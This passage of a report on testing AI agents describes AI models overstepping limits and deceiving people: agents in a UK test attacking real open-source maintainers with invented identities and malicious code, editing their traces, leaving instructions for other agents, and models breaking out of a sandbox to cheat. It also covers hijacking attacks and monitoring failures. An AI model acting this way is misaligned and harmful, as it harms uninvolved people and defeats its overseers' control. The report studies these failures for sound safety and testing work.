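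If agents pass 40% of tasks, the other 60% may include tasks in which they did nothing dangerous. An agent that can't open the file of messages gets the same mark as one that publishes the password. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, and the pattern was similar in Hindi and some other languages. Faulty tools or translations explain some failures across the languages, but the institutes also saw a broader weakness in agents' ability to carry out tasks. Annotators could mark a run "NA" when a technical fault made it impossible to judge, but the published formula divides passes by all tasks, so those runs also lower the pass rate.

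An agent can also look safe because it is incapable. Some agents copied out planted instructions as ordinary text, apparently without recognising them as instructions, and so passed the test without resisting them. A more capable version might understand the instructions and follow them. France's institute proposed asking the judges whether tool calls had worked, which would help to distinguish inability from resistance. Testers can also report the share of harmful requests that an agent completes in full, which is closer to what a criminal would gain from using it.

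The institutes concluded that testers should judge the whole run as well as its result. Reading the transcript can reveal that an agent planned something unsafe but failed for an unrelated reason, or that it carried out a harmful request and then told the user it had refused. The annotators therefore also recorded whether each agent's reasoning, actions and final answer agreed, whether it invented tools or facts, and whether its output was understandable and in the right language. One model answered Telugu tasks in Telugu only about half the time.

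In a few runs, the agent seemed to recognize that it was in a simulation. In one, it invented a false identity, applied for a US social security number, and then advised the user to use such simulations responsibly. The team counted at least two such runs in English for Model A and five for Model B. An agent that treats its environment as simulated may behave worse than it would in real use, or better if it suspects a safety test. The simulated tools could be more realistic, which would reduce the problem. One imitation of GitHub's search, for example, rejected search terms that work on the real site.

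### Automated judges compared with people

Two other models, C and D, judged every run, and people from the participating institutes judged the same runs separately. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the project, reports that Model C disagreed with the human judges on pass or fail about 23% of the time on average, and Model D about 28%. In individual languages, disagreement reached 36% for Model C and 41% for Model D.

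The judges were usually more lenient than people, although both groups were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people failed it for having done part of the task, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. In another task, the judges classified the user's request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless.

How much a judge's errors change a score depends on their direction. Suppose people pass 40 of 100 runs and a judge disagrees with them on 23. If the judge passes 23 runs that people failed, its pass rate is 63%. If it wrongly passes 12 and wrongly fails 11, its pass rate is 41%, which looks accurate even though almost a quarter of its verdicts differ from people's. Testers therefore have to compare verdicts run by run instead of comparing totals.

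South Korea's institute ran into this difficulty when it tested whether larger models behave more safely. They generally did, but one large model was rated less safe on fraud than a smaller model from the same family. Because the institute had relied on the automated judges, it couldn't tell whether the larger model had behaved worse or the judges had mislabelled its runs.

Human judgments are also an imperfect standard. The annotators disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and some used "NA" much more readily than others. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on the pass rules for ambiguous tasks before testing and reporting pass rates separately for each situation.

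Singapore and South Korea later ran a smaller test of whether agents leak data during ordinary work, when no one is attacking them. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* reports that agents in the earlier joint exercise struggled to handle sensitive data even in harmless tasks. The new test had only 12 tasks, such as onboarding an employee, but its tools and environments were closer to those of a real workplace. It covered five types of risk, including failing to recognise a password as sensitive and sending internal information to outsiders (Singapore AISI, 2026).

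### Failures caused by the test environment

In the UK's strand, which measured capability, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, E and F, on 40 hacking puzzles from Cybench and 79 from Intercode, a similar but easier benchmark. They ran each task ten times and varied one setting at a time to see which settings affected the score.

Removing one tool or changing the prompt made little difference. Raising the temperature worsened one model's performance and hardly affected the other's. The full report identifies the model that did worse as Model E, but UK AISI's summary identifies it as Model F. The institutes suggest trying such settings on a few tasks for each model before the main test.

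Doubling Model E's budget of 2.5 million tokens on Cybench produced almost no extra successes, even though the model had used up the original budget in about 81% of its failed attempts. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, more time closed most of the gap between scaffolds. Testers therefore have to raise a limit to find out whether it affects the score.

The institutes also found faults in the test machines, such as missing files, in 13–40% of the tasks that the agents failed. Those tasks could still be solved another way, which a more capable model would probably have found. But the faults may have lowered the scores, and UK AISI advises testers to consider leaving out tasks in which agents repeatedly run into such faults.

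Results also varied between attempts at the same task. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same on 39. The uncertainty in the average score fell over the first five attempts, but ten attempts gave little more precision than five.

### Why the network's guide leaves agents out

A year after publishing the exercise, the network issued a guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide does not cover evaluations of agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them. It says that agents raise further questions of method, which other works treat in more depth. These include the agents' reliability, the design of the scaffold, and the set-up of the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the agent runs).

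It names four such works: NIST's draft on benchmarks, METR's example test protocol, the Princeton study, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, by Zhu and colleagues. The last is about how to build the tests themselves.

The guide also excludes tests of propensity and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. More than one of its exclusions therefore applies to testing whether an agent refuses to commit fraud or whether a stranger can hijack it. None of the four referenced works is mainly about attacks, so they wouldn't give an evaluator a full procedure for testing hijacking.

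The guide does closely match the joint exercise in requiring evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. For agents, that sample would have to consist of whole runs.

### CAISI's hijacking tests

Hijacking means making an agent follow instructions planted in the data it reads. It is possible because current agents generally combine the developer's instructions and outside data into a single input, with no firm barrier between them. An attacker doesn't need access to the agent and can plant instructions in text it will read, such as an email or a web page. Attackers can also plant instructions in tool descriptions, which is a risk for agents that use protocols such as MCP.

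In January 2025 CAISI published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an early study of how to test agents for hijacking. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich that covers office work, travel, the messaging service Slack, and banking. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task for its user comes across data containing an attack. The hijacking succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. CAISI fixed several bugs in the scenarios and added more serious attacker tasks, such as running a malicious program or copying out all of a user's files.

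The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which was among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AISI then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target's workplace.

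A firm that had seen only the 11% figure would have badly underestimated its risk. Testing with old attacks shows whether a developer has dealt with known problems. Real attackers study the system they are targeting, so testers have to do the same, and repeat the work when the model changes. Hijacking tests are therefore harder to standardise than capability tests. Using identical attacks on every model is fair in one sense, but it favours models whose developers have already seen those attacks.

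CAISI also found that averaging success rates over several harmful tasks can mislead. It tested five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but some tasks succeeded much more often and others much less. Stealing files had a low success rate but would do great damage. Running a malicious program had a high success rate and could enable many other attacks.

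An attacker doesn't choose among these tasks at random, so the average doesn't describe anyone's actual risk. For the refund agent, a tester should report separately how often planted text leads it to reveal a customer's address, to change a stored bank account, and to pay out money.

### How repeated attempts change the risk

Most tests try each attack once, but a fraudster can send many invoices. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, it fails with probability 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

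P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 1%, a fraudster who sends 50 invoices has about a 39% chance of at least one success, and one who sends 500 has a chance of more than 99%. So a success rate that looks negligible in a test can lead to an almost certain loss, unless something else stops the attacker after the first few tries.

When CAISI tried each of its five tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The formula predicts almost 100% for q = 0.57 and n = 25, so using the average for q gives the wrong answer.

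The formula has to be applied to each task separately. Suppose the five tasks have success rates of 95%, 90%, 90%, 10% and 0%, which average 57%. After 25 attempts, the first three are almost certain to have succeeded at least once, the fourth has a 93% chance, and the fifth still has none. The new average is 79%, close to what CAISI measured. These rates are invented, but applying the formula to the average q overestimates the average P whenever tasks have different success rates, because P rises steeply at first and then flattens as q grows.

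Attempts may also not be independent. If an agent reliably recognises one piece of planted text, repeating that text 25 times achieves little. An attacker who rewrites the text after each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

### The 2026 competition results

Much larger figures come from a public competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with the UK's AISI, CAISI and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model.

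The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code, or operate a computer through its screen. In most of them, the attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 4.8% for tool use, 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding.

With these rates, the formula gives an attacker a 50% chance of at least one success after eight attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 139 on Claude Opus 4.5. But here too the average combines very different results. Attackers made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and succeeded in only 13 of 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have failed completely in about seven scenarios, not 24. They didn't spread their attempts evenly, which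 may explain part of the gap, but the model was probably much weaker in some scenarios than in others.

The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could watch how the agent responded and submit only their promising attacks for judging. The published rates divide successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% overall. Dividing by the roughly 68,000 submissions would give 12.8%.

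The test design makes the rates overstate real risk in one way and understate it in another. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is seldom true of real attackers, so Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the attack also had to be hidden, so the rates leave out harm that the user would notice afterwards, even though a firm whose agent pays a fraudster loses the money either way. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of cases, and only about half of those also met the rules for its final reply.

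The team later tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A fixed test made of attacks on weak models would therefore make strong models look safer than they are, so testers should disclose which models the attacks came from.

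The same reasoning applies to new models. Of the collected attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro may well be more robust, but nobody had designed those attacks for it, and CAISI's earlier study showed how much that can matter.

More capable models were not clearly safer. The correlation between scores on a science test and the success rate of attacks was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). The developer seemed to matter more, with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models doing best. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI concludes that such comparisons can help users choose a model. They can't measure how safe a firm's own agent is, which also depends on its scaffold, its permissions and the data it reads.

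These figures describe models from 2025, most of them with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds of the competition in 2026, the latest in August. It also describes a three-week contest with prizes for hijacking agents in the scaffolds that customers use, which should reflect real risk more closely than tests in simulated scaffolds.

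### From test results to guidance

In January 2026 NIST asked the public how to secure agents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cited CAISI's work on hijacking and mentioned precautions that some organisations already take, such as giving an agent only the access it needs. NIST received more than 500 responses, according to slides from its *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026).

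NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, May 2026) found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats, that these threats discourage organisations from using agents, and that established security practices still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to give practical guidance, help organisations share information, and promote standards.

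*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a paper written for the think tank Technology Policy Institute, reviewed more than 80 of the more substantial responses. Most respondents favoured adding material on agents to NIST's existing frameworks over creating a new one. Hijacking was the threat they agreed on most. Several companies argued that a model's own refusals are not an adequate defence, and that at least one fixed rule must operate outside the model. For the refund agent, the payment software could be set to send money only to the account that made the original payment. Planted text can't override that rule, though a fraudster could still exploit actions the rule doesn't cover.

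Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents. Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that current US definitions of a security incident don't fit an agent that does harm using access its owner gave it. If the refund agent pays a fraudster, for example, nobody has broken into the firm's systems.

Wallsten and Oh Lam also warn that firms could find a voluntary NIST standard hard to ignore, because courts may treat it as the measure of reasonable care, and insurers and government buyers may require it. A standard built around one company's technical design would then give that company a lasting advantage.

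The responses will inform a set of security controls for agents, based on a catalogue that many organisations already use. NIST's slides from May also show that CAISI is developing hijacking tests with more realistic environments and attackers, including automated attackers, and manually testing agents from US companies that volunteer.

On 9 November, NIST released a draft revision of its vocabulary of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026). It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. According to NIST's bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and ways to limit them. The draft adds a separate index of attacks on agents so that other documents can refer to a specific one.

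Such an index could make test reports easier to compare. A developer that reports a hijacking rate of 1% could state which attacks it tried and what it assumed the attacker knew, and a buyer could see which attacks were missing. The taxonomy provides the terms for this, and NIST intends it to inform later standards and practice guides. Comments are open until 18 December.

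## The UK test in July 2026 in which agents acted outside their limits

In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's own tests acted against outsiders. No user had told them to do so and, unlike in a hijacking test, neither had an attacker. AISI published its account in its *Incident Report* on 4 August.

### A test of hacking skill

AISI wanted to compare two cyber ranges, or simulated networks, one established and one new. In each run, an agent had to find a protected piece of data on the network, working alone over many steps. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs.

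Two choices made the test more permissive than ordinary use. AISI gave the agents open internet access, partly to let them download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous behaviour. Evaluators commonly made both choices as part of elicitation. The agents ran on virtual machines that isolated them from AISI's other systems, but they could still reach other people's systems.

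AISI hadn't told the agents what they must not do online, according to the legal news service Out-Law, which cites the institute's technical report. Earlier models hadn't seemed to need such instructions. In some runs AISI had also misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that the task had no solution within its intended scope. The misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

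### An alert on the fourth day

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related tests, and cut its own staff's access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

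That hour is a good response time, but it is measured from the alert, and the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July. AISI detected it through general network monitoring because it had no system for watching an evaluation as it ran.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading. It found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

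In the worst sequence, the agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means inserting malicious code into software that other people use. It researched the project's maintainers (the people who decide which changes to accept), invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change.

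Agents also sent people files and messages to try to get them or their coding tools to run malicious code, and planted instructions where other AI systems might follow them. Planting such instructions is hijacking with an agent as the attacker. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because of human vigilance, not a technical barrier.

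Misconduct occurred in nine of the 43 runs (21%), but this is not a reliable estimate of Mythos 5's rate of misconduct in tests like this one, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the instructions and used them. Resetting the simulated network between runs would not have prevented this, because the messages were on GitHub, outside that network.

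AISI stresses that the public can't get these models in the configurations it tested, but this is less reassuring for Mythos 5. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers that model by invitation for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5. The invited organisations therefore share that part of AISI's setup, though they don't necessarily give the model open internet access or a task that seems impossible.

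### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

A week before AISI's alert, OpenAI had disclosed a different kind of failure, in which its models left an isolated test environment, gained internet access without permission, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, calls it the first publicly known incident of its kind. The models did this to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and nobody had directed them to.

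AISI's agents used the internet connection that AISI had given them, and none tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's systems. A rule requiring only that agents be unable to leave the sandbox would have covered OpenAI's case but not AISI's.

AISI is a government body with no model to sell, and GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. AISI's case therefore does not fit well with the suspicion of some commentators, noted by Out-Law, that the developers were staging a publicity stunt.

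### Whether the agent acted as if the people were real

During the test, Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so it may have taken them for characters in the exercise. If it did, the obvious remedy would be to give agents better information. AISI said in its first report that the evidence on whether Mythos 5 had made this mistake was mixed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI to test this explanation.

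On long jobs, a scaffold periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary so the work still fits in the model's memory. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so an unsupported guess that they were simulated had entered the agent's notes. The team made the wording neutral, then added between 0 and 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person or that the internet was real.

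Starting from each summary, they either let the agent continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the tool results so that nothing reached the outside world, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But its behaviour didn't change, and even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The team counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so the 25 runs would not necessarily all have led to successful attacks. The replays also began after the agent had settled on its plan, which probably makes the rate much higher than it would be from a fresh start.

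A direct order worked far better than the factual clarifications alone. When the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, the agent continued in only three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often plainly bad. It treated a settings file for an AI coding assistant as proof that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers have such a file. It argued that no responsible exercise would have it attack a real stranger, so this stranger must be part of the exercise. That argument assumes the attack was the intended solution. The team listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that would let the agent continue. In one set of replays, the agent became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, without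 any new evidence.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish the task. They describe their evidence for that cause as fairly indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. They also rely on the model's written reasoning and answers, which they can't check independently, so the replays can't establish what Mythos 5 "knew" in July. The replays do show that correct answers about harm are poor evidence of safe behaviour, since a tester who only questioned the agent would have passed it.

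Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. Three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) still showed a clear gap when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real.

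Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published alongside AISI's findings in October, agrees that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic built the model and AISI designed the test, so each had a stake in who was blamed. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR for an outside review.

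### How other models behaved

AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the July behaviour was a fluke. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and named a permitted target. The table shows how often each model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason in its reasoning for not going further |
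|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

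The two models with zeros stopped for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it had met or expected an obstacle, so it might go further where the attack is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was out of bounds. Opus 4.8's figure is probably too low, because the model ran out of memory before the turn limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, while OpenAI's got worse from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues don't rule out better training, but the newer models also recognised much more often that they were in an alignment test, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

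### What a testing standard should require

The US government has drawn lessons too. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten key practices in five stages, with separate definitions of a control incident and a near-miss. Agreed terms would make evaluators' reports easier to compare. The July events can be counted as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions, so an evaluator that reports one incident may have had far more serious problems than another that reports five.

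*Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November, covers tests where agents can run code or reach networks, or where testers have reduced the model's safeguards. It tells organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access, and to give it short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. It also warns against relying only on prompts or on the model's own safeguards.

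The replays support that warning. An explicit prohibition cut attacks sharply, so a test's instructions should include one. But an agent that ignores a prohibition in three runs out of 25 needs a barrier as well. AISI (2026) now also says that the environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it had tightened its network controls, started monitoring tests as they run, and reviewed how it designs them, and it was resuming most of its work. Internet access used to be standard in its cyber tests, but staff must now justify it each time.

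The limits in a test's instructions must also allow the agent to succeed. AISI requires outside authors to provide one solved example, but that doesn't prove that every later version of the prompt is sound. AISI is now adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. A tester could run those checks whenever the prompt changes.

Logging made the review possible, but reviewers also have to know which logs to read. AISI has scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, iTnews reports. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. That scan relied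 on an AI agent's search and missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Reading an agent's reasoning isn't enough either. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its own after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of those cases, because the model's bad arguments made its actions look legitimate. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch agents are weakening. In July, the alarm came from network traffic, which doesn't depend on how an agent describes its actions. A standard should therefore require a record of every outside connection, kept separately from the transcript.

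A stop mechanism has to work as fast as the agent does. AISI's staff needed up to an hour to shut everything down, and an agent can do a lot in that time. Automatic blocks on out-of-scope connections are faster, and people can then decide whether to end the run. The Australian guidance tells testers to practise emergency shutdowns in advance. This takes little effort and would also show whether anyone is available to do it at night or on a weekend, such as Saturday 25 July.

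None of this is binding in Britain yet. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) aims at good practice that could later inform formal standards. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models.

### Realism against containment

AISI opened the connection because every restriction makes a test less realistic, and the score may then understate what a criminal could do with the same model. That was reasonable for weaker models, but the institute says it failed to revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

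A full simulation removes the danger to outsiders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of that model before its release, in scenarios where a language model invented every website and reply. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% rate of attempted attacks may not carry over to the real internet. The attacks still broke the limits of the task as given, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated. The July test supports that advice, because Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them.

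Testers can avoid some of the conflict by using different environments for different questions. To measure hacking skill, they can give agents a closed range, stored copies of useful websites, and downloads from approved sources, as CAISI does in its security tests. That would have given AISI's agents the tools they needed without letting them open accounts or write to strangers. To find out whether an agent would target strangers if it could, testers can use a simulation and accept some doubt about the result. A standard could require testers to justify giving a dangerous agent an open connection to the public with its safeguards off, since few questions require it.

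### The people the agents targeted

AISI told GitHub before it published its report, worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had dealt with, and contacted other affected parties. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected by its four cases. This is more than the law on AI testing clearly requires, but the people targeted are still poorly served. The three changes AISI promised all concern its own systems and tests, and none covers how soon the people targeted should be told about an attack, what they should be told, or who pays for the time they spend checking their accounts and code.

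"No real-world harm" is also a narrow measure. A maintainer who had never agreed to take part in an experiment had to fend off malicious code and a group of invented people arguing for it. A member of the public suspected the code and examined it in a secure environment. Their caution stopped an attack that the test's own controls should have stopped, and AISI counts that attack as having failed.

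A standard could require testers to notify the people affected within a set time of discovering an incident, and to list the accounts, messages and files that the agent left behind. A deadline alone wouldn't help people affected by incidents that nobody has discovered. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026, but the company didn't identify it until August, so the system's owner waited about seven months to hear about it.

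## METR's review of Anthropic's claim of low risk

On 14 August 2026, ten days after AISI reported the July incident, Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the risks from its models, including Mythos 5, and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. METR reviewed that rating in October and agreed with it as a best guess, but thought the evidence was far too weak for anyone to be confident in it. The case shows how a developer turns test results into a claim about risk, and how much that claim depends on things other than the tests.

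### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Model 2 could therefore do harm inside the company even if no customer ever uses it.

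Anthropic assessed a fairly narrow threat, in which a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions and makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, such as a model doing deliberately poor safety research, hiding a backdoor in code for a later model to use, or copying itself to outside computers. Honest mistakes and careless code don't count. Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. A computation can meet this definition even if the output looks harmless.

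Anthropic breaks the expected harm from misalignment into three factors:

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of that harm that nobody prevents

It then makes separate claims about three kinds of misalignment.

| Kind of misalignment | Claim about the danger | Claim about preventing catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive (appears in a broad range of situations) | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
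| Unknown, severe and context-dependent (appears only in narrow conditions) | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Much of this depends on a further claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks Anthropic relies on. If a model can't hide sabotage, seeing none is good evidence that there is none. In Anthropic's tests, models did badly at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. Anthropic also cites its experience with earlier models, its tests of how the current ones behave, and experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave and found the results easy to spot.

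*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, explains that these claims together would imply a very low risk, which was Anthropic's rating in February. Anthropic raised its rating to "low" because it had become less certain. According to SiliconANGLE, the company attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models attacked outside systems during tests. The AISI incident began ten days after the cut-off date for Anthropic's report, and the company hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts when it published.

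The factors in the formula aren't independent, because a model that is good at hiding is both more likely to have an undiscovered problem and harder to stop. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has an undetected tendency to sabotage, and that staff would prevent half the harm. The expected harm is then 0.5% of the full amount. If the model is good at hiding, the chance might be 10% and staff might prevent only a tenth of the harm, which raises the expected harm to 9%, or 18 times as much. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert capabilities were false. Mowshowitz rejects the "somewhat likely" in the table for a similar reason. If pervasive misalignment exists, Anthropic has failed to notice it and so probably isn't preventing the harm.

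### METR's verdict

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged for METR that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

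METR's agreement is therefore a weak endorsement of Anthropic's method. If the next model has the missing abilities, METR's main reason for agreeing no longer applies, even if the rest of Anthropic's case stays the same.

The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact parts of it, but made no redactions. METR says that the changes it made after Anthropic's comments were minor and affected none of its conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which no outside reader could have discovered. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a reply.

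By the time the review came out, Anthropic had agreed to give METR much more access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a six-person METR team would get company hardware, office space, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic has no veto over publication of the team's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

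The public may still see little of the evidence. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust both METR's access to the evidence and its judgment in interpreting it.

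### An argument from what models can't do

METR's main reason for agreeing can support a conclusion of low risk only if three premises are true:

1. A model would need certain abilities to cause the harm, such as sabotaging research for weeks without anyone noticing.
2. In tests, the models lacked those abilities.
3. The tests drew out everything the models could do.

Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be about 73% sure that all three are true. If any of them is false, the risk may still be low for other reasons, but the tests no longer show that it is.

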